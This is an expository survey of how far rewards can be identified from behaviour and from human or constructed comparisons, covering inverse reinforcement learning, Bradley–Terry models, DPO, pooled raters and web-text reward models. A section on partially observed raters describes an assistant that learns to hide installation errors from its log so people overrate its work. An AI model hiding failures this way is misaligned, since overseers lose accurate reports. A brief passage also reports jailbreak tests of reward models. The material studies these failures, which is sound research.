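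An experimenter who fully controls the transitions can measure a state-based reward to any precision, up to scale and an added constant. The experimenter first finds the best state by repeatedly pairing the candidates and letting the agent stay in one or move to the other, which halves the number of candidates each time. A similar search finds the worst state. The experimenter then lets the agent choose, in every remaining state, between staying and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which the agent switches from one choice to the other gives that state's place on the scale. Because each experiment tests all the states at once, measuring 1,000 states to a precision of 0.01 would take about 27 experiments.

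Nobody has that much control over a real environment. In simulations on a 100-square grid, Amin and Singh let the experimenter only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even with the best single maze and setting they tried, the largest error in the estimated rewards was above 5, so one maze was a poor basis for distinguishing the large reward from the small ones.

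Cao and colleagues obtain a stronger result by assuming a particular kind of noise. Their agent maximises her rewards plus a bonus for unpredictability, which is a known constant λ times the entropy of her choices. If π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, the rewards that explain her behaviour are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v(s) is the total she expects from state s, including the bonus. Her behaviour determines the first term but leaves v completely free. This is one unknown number per state, and the last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v.

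A second driver with the same rewards but a different discount factor can supply the missing information. Set λ = 1, and let D be v(airport) − v(station). Then

R(drive to airport) − R(wait at station) = log(odds of leaving the station) − γD,

R(wait at airport) − R(wait at station) = log(π(wait|airport)/π(wait|station)) + (1 − γ)D.

Watching one driver gives the logarithms but not D. The second driver has her own discount factor γ and D, but her left-hand sides must match the first driver's. This gives two linear equations in the two unknown values of D, which have exactly one solution whenever the discount factors differ. That solution determines the rewards up to an added constant.

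Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward in this sense if they are value-distinguishing, meaning that no pair of value functions could explain the same change in reward in both environments unless at least one is constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that an analyst can calculate. The equations for the two experts form a matrix with two columns per state, and the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is one less than its total number of columns. In the paper's simulation of a grid with 100 squares, two experts whose moves went astray at different rates were enough to identify the reward, as were two who differed only in their discount factor.

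Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts identifies the reward if part of the state evolves by itself, as the weather does. For example, a bonus for every action on rainy days changes nobody's behaviour, because nobody can make it rain. This particular ambiguity need not matter for prediction. In a grid with wind, observing four experts under different winds didn't determine the reward, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a wind that none of them had faced. They also prove that the learned reward transfers to a new environment exactly when observing another expert there would not narrow the reward further.

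Restricting the possible rewards can also remove the ambiguity. In Rolland and colleagues' model of a firm's investment decisions, productivity changes independently of those decisions, and the matrix had a rank of 552, but identification required 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the behaviour of two experts was enough to identify it exactly.

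These guarantees require all the experts to share one reward function, but a patient driver and an impatient one may differ in their rewards as well as their patience. The equations can also be close to unsolvable. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities then become large errors in the reward, so checking only the rank may be too optimistic.

### A rational agent and her opposite

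Every result so far assumes a known relation between what the agent wants and what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that must infer that relation too. They call the relation a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. A planner and a reward explain the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

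Any reward can then explain any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the policy π. The taxi driver may be choosing well under the reward R, choosing as badly as possible under −R, or following a fixed routine with no preferences. She may also be looking only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. All four accounts predict the same behaviour. Observing her in new environments cannot distinguish the first two, since the worst choice under −R is always the best choice under R.

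Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably distinguish the true reward R from its opposite, −R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Changing R to −R and reversing the planner makes that program only a few symbols longer.

A preference for simplicity also has trouble ruling out the fixed-routine explanation, which has no reward behind it. Even if the true planner and reward have a very short program, running that program produces the policy, and a few more symbols turn the policy into a fixed routine. The fixed-routine explanation is therefore never much longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true one is usually much longer, because it must specify how strong each of a person's biases is, and they point out that people disagree about which choices are rational.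 Even if their conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity would not reliably favour the true reward over its opposite.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation has a one-symbol name. But it holds in any ordinary language, because negation and applying a function are short operations there. Caution does not solve the problem either, because if every reward remains possible, then for any policy there is a reward under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

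Yet people constantly infer each other's wishes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as well, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions because each concerns what counts as a reasonable choice or a plausible desire. One example is the Boltzmann model's assumption that β is positive, which makes better actions more likely and so excludes the driver who seeks out the worst option. In IRL, then, identifying the reward depends heavily on assumptions about the agent as well as on its behaviour.

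### When the model of the agent is wrong

If a driver takes a long route because a bridge is closed, a learning algorithm that assumes the bridge is open may wrongly infer that she prefers the scenery on the long route. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such errors about the available options can be catastrophic. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them, so a better model is useful even if it is imperfect.

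The standard model assumes exponential discounting, which probably doesn't fit people. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider a person whose weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t) instead of γᵗ. Buying a gym membership is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, the benefits afterwards 30 and going home 0. Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

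If she doesn't foresee this change, she buys the membership and never uses it. A learner that assumes she chooses optimally with ordinary discounting, and that sets the reward for going home to 0, must infer that buying a membership is worth at least 0 to her and that exercise isn't worth the effort. Both inferences conflict with her original plan.

Correcting the discount function would remove that mistake. But Skalse and Abate prove that, when agents discount in this way, even a learner with the right model of their behaviour generally cannot infer enough about the reward from what they do to identify the correct optimal policy.

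## Rewards fitted to people's comparisons

A person who cannot drive may still be able to tell which of two routes is better. Learning from comparisons requires people only to judge behaviour, not to produce it. The learner still needs an assumption about how people's judgments depend on what they value, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose people choose response A over response B with probability p, and let d be A's fitted score minus B's. The pair contributes

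−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

to the population loss. The derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the minimum is where σ(d) = p, which means

d = log(p/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference.

If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, the Bradley–Terry model scores A one point above B and B one point above C, so A is two points above C even if nobody compared them. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the scores are identified if a chain of comparisons links every pair of responses and a convention, such as making the scores add up to 0, fixes their overall level. If the responses fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, the data don't determine the difference between the groups' levels. More comparisons within the groups don't change this, but comparing a response from one group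 with a response from another fixes the difference between those two groups.

A finite dataset must meet a stricter condition. If A beat B in all three of their comparisons and neither was compared with anything else, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows, so no finite gap is best. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) with the exact condition for a unique solution. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it in terms of a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it beat at least once. It must be possible to get from any response to any other by following the arrows. A prompt with one pair of responses and one recorded choice never meets this condition, so the size of the fitted gap depends on what the network learned from other prompts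 and on when training stopped. Repeating the comparison would solve this problem, because someone would eventually pick the other response.

### A free constant for every prompt

People normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding the same number to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. If people choose A over B 88% of the time and C over D 73% of the time, the two sets of scores below fit their choices equally well.

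| Response | Scores | Scores after adding 5 for the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 2 | 2 |
| Recipe B | 0 | 0 |
| Translation C | 1 | 6 |
| Translation D | 0 | 5 |

The better recipe has the highest score in the first set but scores below both translations in the second. A company that releases every response with a score over 1.5 would release only A under the first set, but A, C and D under the second. We can't determine which set is right from comparisons within prompts, however many we collect. A trained reward model produces definite scores, but their level for each prompt comes from the network and its training, or from a convention such as centring the scores. Comparing two policies by their average scores is still valid if both answer the same prompts, because the constants cancel.

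Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this freedom to train a policy without a separate reward model. They start from the usual objective, which is to maximise the average score minus a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π_ref. The best policy gives response y to prompt x with probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

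where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive. But solving the equation for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

and the last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts the first term in place of the score and adjusts the policy itself until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

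Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, A scores one point higher than B, and β is 1. The best policy gives A 40.5% of the time and B 59.5%. The logarithms of 40.5/20 and 59.5/80 are 0.70 and −0.30, which differ by one point, as the original scores do. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the policy nor the two logarithms.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same best policy, and under mild assumptions every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form that DPO uses. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for finding the best policy, by the test of Skalse and colleagues. But DPO does not bring the score differences any closer to what people value. It relies on the same model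 of how people choose, and if that model is wrong, DPO trains the policy towards the wrong optimum, with no explicit reward model to inspect.

Whatever the intended target, the Bradley–Terry model can fail to fit people's comparisons. Its scores can reproduce the preference probabilities only if, for any options A, B and C, the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. The best fit gives all three options the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair. This fit is unique up to a constant added to every score. More data would make the misfit obvious but would not remove it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) therefore starts from the preference probabilities and examines when Bradley–Terry scores can represent them.

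### What people compare when they compare behaviour

When the comparisons are between segments of behaviour instead of single responses, designers usually assume that people tend to prefer the segment with the larger total reward, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this assumption can leave the optimal behaviour undetermined in three situations, even if it describes people perfectly.

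Comparisons can fail to identify the reward when people never make mistakes. One proof uses gambles, where error-free choices show only the order of the outcomes. Knox and colleagues also give a proof without any chance events. For example, suppose an agent can finish a task by a one-step shortcut with a penalty of 3 or by a route of two steps. If each step of the route has a penalty of 1, the route is better, with a total penalty of 2. If each has a penalty of 2, the shortcut is better. A person who compares single steps prefers either step of the route to the shortcut in both cases, so the answers are identical however many comparisons the person makes. Occasional mistakes would make the two cases distinguishable, as they do with gambles.

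The assumption also fails when the agent's actions affect when a task ends. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so it should hurry. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the agent should now avoid reaching the goal. But if people compare three-step segments, both totals rise by 6 and the preference probabilities stay the same, whether or not people make mistakes. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their experiments. Comparisons between segments of different lengths would reveal the constant. The earlier result that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition depends on having such comparisons.

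Finally, if each segment is a single step, the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor. An agent that can get a reward of 3 now or 4 one step later should wait if the discount factor is 0.9, because 3.6 is more than 3, but not if it is 0.5. Single-step comparisons would be the same for both discount factors, while comparisons of longer segments could differ. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of comparisons to train language models treat each response as a single step. If nothing follows the response, there is no later reward to discount, so the missing information matters mainly for systems that must plan over a whole conversation or task.

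Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call its regret. Let V*(s) be the total reward from state s if the agent acts optimally. Where actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the segment + V*(end)),

and the probability of preferring a segment is the logistic function of the other segment's regret minus its own. Take an agent five steps from its goal, with a cost of 1 per step. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while two steps away have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the steps towards the goal. Where outcomes are uncertain, the definition changes so that a good decision followed by bad luck still has no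 regret.

A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. With unlimited comparisons of all segments, the segments that no other segment beats therefore show all the optimal actions, whether or not people make mistakes. This identifies the set of optimal policies in each of the three situations, but not the reward itself.

The guarantee depends on people judging regret, so they must know what the best behaviour would achieve from the start and from the end of each segment. This is a demanding requirement, and Knox and colleagues accept that people are less likely to meet it where they lack expertise. If they do meet it, their comparisons already contain much of what the designers wanted to learn.

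To find out which model fits people better, the researchers taught participants to steer a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. The regret model predicted those choices better than partial return did, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

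With about 180 or more preferences, the rewards learned with either model always produced near-optimal driving policies. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model produced them more often. The partial return model needed pairs that the researchers had added specifically to improve it, and without them its policy was worse than moving at random. The evidence comes from one small task whose rewards the participants had just learned. The task had no chance events, so the researchers could not test how people treat luck.

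### Raters who want different things

The discussion so far has assumed that one reward explains everyone's choices. In practice, designers fit a single score to the pooled choices of many people, whose rewards may differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score is. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice.

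Suppose people compare every pair of responses equally often. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to A's score is zero, which gives

Σ_b σ(r(A) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(A is preferred to b),

where both sums run over the other responses b. The right-hand side adds up how often A beats each of the others. The left-hand side grows with A's score, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Ranking candidates by their average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores so that an optimum always exists, which does not change the ranking.)

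With two responses, the Borda count is majority rule. Suppose 51% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value is 0.51 for A and 4.9 for B. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 51% of the comparisons and its score is higher by log(51/49), or about 0.04. The policy then learns to give A, even though its average value is about a tenth of B's.

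Now suppose the 49% value B at only 0.5. B's average value falls to 0.245, below A's, but every choice stays the same. No ranking computed from these choices alone can be right in both cases, and asking more people would only give a more precise estimate of the 51%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that deterministically turns such comparisons into scores can always rank responses by average utility.

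Mistakes give some information about how strongly people prefer an option, as they did for a single person. If everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, people who prefer A by one point pick it only 73% of the time, while people who prefer B by 10 points almost never pick A. A then wins just 37% of comparisons, and the fitted score correctly puts B first. But this works only if the majority makes enough mistakes. If the 51% prefer A by 4 points, they pick it 98.2% of the time, and A wins 50.1% of all comparisons. The fitted score then puts A first again, although the average values are 2.04 for A and 4.9 for B.

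With more than two responses, the ranking of A and B also depends on what else people compare. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins an average of 51% of its comparisons, B wins 74.5% and C wins 24.5%. B now comes first because it always beats C, even though a majority still prefers A to B. Adding C, which everyone ranks below B, has reversed the order of A and B. The people who prefer A could put it back in first place by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B to 49%, raise C to 50% and leave A at 51%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which the Borda count is known for.

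Pooling recovers the ranking by average utility under some conditions, for instance when people's departures from the average are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution for every response. This is plausible when the departures come from random lapses of attention, but less so when one response matters enormously to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the students who need it.

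Average utility is not the only reasonable target. It gives a lot of influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Designers may prefer majority rule or the Borda count, but they should at least know that they have chosen a different target.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the one trained on all the data and 3.7% for the one trained only on the harmlessness data. However, the harmlessness model was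 no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In the better of two versions, ranking responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The learned spread is useful as a warning but should not be taken literally, because a 51% win rate is compatible with many distributions. The result depends on assuming a form for the distribution and treating the scores of the two responses as independent.

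### Extra data that separates the raters

Several recent results show which additional observations would reveal what pooled choices leave open. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a single pair of responses and anonymous raters who must pick one. The choices then identify only the overall balance of preference. An even split could arise in at least three ways:

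| Cause of the even split | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Raters abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick A and half always pick B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Designers could average out the variation when raters waver, personalise the system when raters fall into two camps, or ask a better question when nobody has a preference. Distinguishing these three cases requires both asking the same raters twice, which reveals lasting disagreement, and letting them abstain, which reveals missing preferences. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this only in simulations built to match their theorems, which is reasonable for a claim about what data can identify in principle.

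To learn how strongly people feel, designers need to know each person's rate of mistakes, not just that a disagreement lasts. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many comparisons from one person who follows the Bradley–Terry model would recover that person's utilities up to a constant, but that this does not work with a mixture of unlabelled users who each give one answer. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many comparisons per person would be enough to rank language models by average utility.

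The obvious method works badly. It estimates each person's utility difference from d repeated comparisons, cuts off estimates at the edge of the possible range, and averages over people. The cutoff biases the estimates by an amount of order 1/√d, and averaging over more people does not remove this bias. If A wins W of the d comparisons, Aiyer and Shao instead estimate the difference as H_W − H_(d−W), in units where β is 1, with H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0. The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the true log-odds, so the bias shrinks exponentially as d grows.

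In the case where 51% of people prefer A by 4 points and 49% prefer B by 10, the estimate's expected average still favours A when each person makes one, two or three comparisons, however many people take part. With four comparisons each, it correctly favours B by 0.004, and with ten, by 0.039. Detecting the lead at four comparisons would take a very large number of people.

In general, the number of comparisons each person must make grows like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two of the models. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of comparisons per person. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. Real datasets still have far too few comparisons per person. Aiyer and Shao mention that LM Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of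 fewer than three each. The theorem also treats a person's repeated answers as independent, but someone who remembers their previous answer will probably give it again, in which case four identical answers would reflect memory more than strength of feeling.

Stronger assumptions about the population can replace the repeats. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* reports a 2022 proof that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is identified for almost all parameter values, up to swapping the groups' names, if there are at least five items and people compare every pair. Five may be the threshold because five items give ten pairwise win rates for nine unknowns (four score differences per group and the groups' relative size), while four items give only six win rates for seven unknowns. The pooled choices can therefore reveal hidden groups, provided there are exactly two and each group's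 members share the same scores. This approach can't be used in the 51% example, which has only two responses.

Even when feedback identifies the target, there may be no efficient way to learn it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, find that a single policy best serves different types of user by following their average reward, and that a learner with full feedback from every type can find this policy in the limit. But they prove that no loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, can find it while using the data efficiently.

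### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even one rater with stable wishes can mislead the learner if the rater doesn't see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that installs software while a person reads its log. If the person saw everything and chose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the choices would be enough to find the best policy, as with the noisy comparisons of whole trajectories described earlier. A person who sees only the log must judge by what probably happened.

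Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and not attempting one is worth 0. The assistant can suppress error messages, but the person thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure. To that person, an empty log looks worth −0.5 and a log that shows the error looks worth −5, so ordinary training rewards the assistant for hiding the error. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy scores better by making people overestimate its performance.

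Too much suspicion causes a different error. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 and normally leaves no message. A long log would prove success but annoy the reader, reducing the value to 5. If the person thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, it looks worth 3, so the assistant learns to print the long log. This is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that people don't underestimate its results. Lang and colleagues prove that when the log depends only on what happened, any policy that is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one shows at least one of these errors relative to a truly optimal policy that the learned reward does not favour. The result also covers DPO. More choices from people who see the same things and hold the same beliefs would reproduce the error more exactly.

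If the designers know what people believe, they can sometimes undo the error. Let G list the true value of every possible course of events, and let each row of a matrix B contain the probabilities that a person assigns to them after seeing a particular log. The person compares logs by their entries in BG. A change G′ to the true values is therefore undetectable if BG′ = 0, meaning that it averages to zero under every belief. It is a real possibility only if some reward function could produce it, because a course of events is worth the discounted sum of the rewards for its states. With Γ as the matrix that turns rewards into these sums, Lang and colleagues' condition for recovering G up to a constant is

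ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

In words, any nonzero change that comes from a reward function must be detectable. The designers must also know B, and people's choices, given their beliefs, must follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the log sometimes records that the assistant made no attempt. People's choices then place an empty log 3 points above a recorded non-attempt. If the designers know that people interpret an empty log as a 50% chance of success, they can solve 0.5v = 3 for the value of success, v, which is 6. The long log is worth 5, so it is correctly the worse option.

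But suppose the log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and people think the two cases are equally likely. Success might be worth 6 in both cases, or 2 without suppression and 10 with it. The average is 6 under either pair of values, so people would make the same choices between logs, but under the second pair the best policy suppresses the messages. More comparisons of the logs can't determine which pair is correct, even with an exact model of people's beliefs.

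Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated people in four versions of the installation task. Ordinary training failed in all four. Training that took account of the beliefs found the optimal policy in three. In one of those three, the theory had left the answer ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

In practice, designers know people's beliefs only roughly. Where the condition holds, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in B causes an error in G that is at most proportional to it. But the factor can be large. Suppose success is worth 6 and people think an empty log has a 5% chance of meaning success. They will value the log at 0.3, and a designer who assumes 4% will infer that success is worth 7.5. If a system is complex, people probably don't have beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues mention mixing cheap evaluations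 of this kind with expensive ones in which the rater sees everything. A few of the expensive ones would show whether people really value suppressed error messages at 10.

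## Rewards trained on real text against constructed alternatives

A program can generate the comparisons used to train a reward model without human raters. It pairs the real ending of a web page with a different one, and training treats the real ending as the chosen response and the other as the rejected response. The design of the negative sampler, the procedure that produces the rejected responses, then largely determines what the reward model learns.

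Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for text in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They estimate that using a GPT-4-class model to write and judge the 340,025 pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, would cost about $2,170. Their other argument, that human and model judgments are noisy and subjective, matters more because this cost is modest. Web text provides comparisons almost for free, as long as real continuations tend to be better than constructed ones by the designers' criteria.

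### From web pages to comparisons

The method has five steps:

1. Join the web pages into one stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and cut it into pieces of 1,536.
2. Split each piece into a prefix of 512 tokens, which serves as the prompt, and a continuation of 1,024. The break may fall in the middle of a sentence.
3. Take a batch of B pieces with prefixes p₁, …, p_B and continuations r₁, …, r_B. For each prefix pᵢ, call its own continuation rᵢ chosen and the other B − 1 continuations rejected. A batch of 32 gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.
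4. Score the continuations with a pretrained language model that has a new output layer producing a single number, and average the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ)), over all the comparisons.
5. Add a centring penalty, which is 0.01 times the sum of the average squared score of the chosen continuations and that of the rejected ones. Adjust the model to lower the total, and repeat with the next batch.

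One page in the data contains a problem about finding the height of a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a space diagonal of 56 feet. The answer, 16 feet, is followed by a note thanking readers for reporting mistakes and a list of similar problems. Training splits the page into a prefix and a continuation, and treats everything after the split as chosen, including the thanks. The rejected continuations come from other maths pages, so they share much of the vocabulary and format but don't follow from the prefix. Fan and colleagues argue that this stops the model from relying on crude cues such as subject or style.

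### The ratio that the scores estimate

Suppose the reward model can give any score to any continuation. For a prefix x, let μ(y|x) be the probability that the real continuation is y, and let ν(y) be the probability that the sampler produces y. Training can compare two continuations a and b in two ways. With probability μ(a|x)ν(b), a is the real one and b the constructed one. With probability μ(b|x)ν(a), it is the other way round. The training data therefore "prefer" a in a fraction

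p = μ(a|x)ν(b) / [μ(a|x)ν(b) + μ(b|x)ν(a)]

of their comparisons. As with people's choices, the loss is lowest when the score difference equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives

s(x, a) − s(x, b) = log(μ(a|x)/ν(a)) − log(μ(b|x)/ν(b)).

Every pair satisfies this equation if

s(x, y) = log(μ(y|x)/ν(y)) + φ(x),

where φ(x) can be any number that depends only on the prefix. The optimum is the log ratio of the real distribution to the sampler's, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, prove. If a continuation makes up 30% of real continuations and 10% of the sampler's output, its score is log 3, or 1.10, plus the constant.

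Unlike people's preferences, these comparisons can't form a cycle, because the sampler draws the rejected continuation independently of the real one. The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right here, so the remaining doubt is whether the designers want to reward the ratio of a continuation's probability in real text to its probability under the sampler.

Learning from such a contrast predates reward models. Li and colleagues trace their loss to noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010 for probability models whose normalising constant is impractical to compute. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish real data from artificial noise. If the two are equally common, the best classifier assigns y a probability μ(y)/(μ(y) + ν(y)) of being real, and the log-odds are log(μ(y)/ν(y)). The statistician chose the noise and so knows ν, and can add log ν(y) to recover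 log μ(y). In 2018, Ma and Collins analysed a version that ranks a real item above noise items, which is closer to the Bradley–Terry loss. Reward modelling omits the log ν(y) correction, so the score still depends on the sampler.

In Fan and colleagues' method, the rejected continuations come from the same corpus as the real ones, so ν(y) is simply μ(y), the frequency of y in the corpus as a whole. Apart from the constant, the score becomes

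log(μ(y|x)/μ(y)) = log(μ(x, y)/(μ(x)μ(y))),

which is the pointwise mutual information of the prefix and the continuation. It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were unrelated. A language model that predicted text perfectly could compute it without further training, by subtracting the log-probability of y on its own from its log-probability after x.

Scoring answers by association can rank a wrong answer above the right one. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 2, and 60% of the pages containing the problem give 2 while 10% give 17. If 2 is the answer on 20% of all pages and 17 on 1%, the right answer scores log(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 and the wrong one scores log(0.10/0.01) = 2.30. The wrong answer scores higher because it is more specific to this problem, although pages containing the problem are six times as likely to give 2.

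The derivation also assumes shared support, meaning that the sampler can produce every continuation that can follow a prefix in real text, and no others. If the sampler never produces a real continuation, that continuation's ratio is infinite and the loss keeps falling as its score grows. A finite corpus cannot guarantee shared support, since a passage of 1,024 tokens will rarely occur twice. The score a trained model gives a new passage therefore depends on how the network generalises from similar ones.

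### Free constants and nuisance features

Fan and colleagues compare only continuations of the same prefix, so φ(x) stays free for every prefix, just as comparisons within prompts left a constant free for every prompt. Li and colleagues, who train a reward model on image captions, compare each chosen caption in a batch with every rejected caption, including those for other images. Most comparisons then involve captions for different images, so raising all the scores for one image would change the loss, and only one constant for the whole dataset stays free. Once the designers fix it, scores are comparable across images, but they still give only the ratio of a caption's probability among real captions to its probability under the sampler. A ratio of 3 implies a 75% chance that a caption is real in an even mixture of real and constructed captions, not a 75% chance that it is accurate.

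The same ratio determines when the score depends on a nuisance feature. Li and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2026 version of Fan and colleagues' paper, with an invariance theorem that gives the weight of such a feature in the unrestricted optimum. They also work out the case of length. It drops out if, for any given content, real and constructed responses have the same distribution of lengths. Matching the lengths overall is not enough. Suppose half of the captions are about animals and half about buildings, and the proportions of short and long captions are as follows:

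| | Real | Constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, short | 40% | 10% |
| Animals, long | 10% | 40% |
| Buildings, short | 10% | 40% |
| Buildings, long | 40% | 10% |

Half of the captions in each column are short, but a short caption about animals has a ratio of 4 and a long one has a ratio of 1/4. The optimal reward therefore scores the short one higher by log 16, or 2.77 points. For buildings, it scores the long one higher by the same amount.

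A feature held constant in every comparison can still affect the score. Fan and colleagues' continuations are all 1,024 tokens long, so the loss provides no evidence about how the score should change with length. When the trained model compares a short response with a long one, any effect of length on the score comes from the network and its earlier training.

### Right and wrong answers on two topics

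Li and colleagues use a small model to show what association leaves out. Every response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. The context affects which topic is likely, but a fixed fraction η of responses is correct whatever the context and topic. Suppose η is 0.8, and a prompt about geometry leads to a geometry response 90% of the time and an algebra response 10% of the time, while each topic makes up half of the corpus. With unrelated responses as negatives, the optimum is:

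| Response | Probability after the prompt | Probability in the corpus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, correct | 0.72 | 0.40 | log 1.8 = 0.59 |
| Geometry, incorrect | 0.18 | 0.10 | log 1.8 = 0.59 |
| Algebra, correct | 0.08 | 0.40 | log 0.2 = −1.61 |
| Algebra, incorrect | 0.02 | 0.10 | log 0.2 = −1.61 |

Correct geometry responses are four times as common as incorrect ones both after the prompt and in the corpus, so the ratio gives the correct and incorrect versions the same score.

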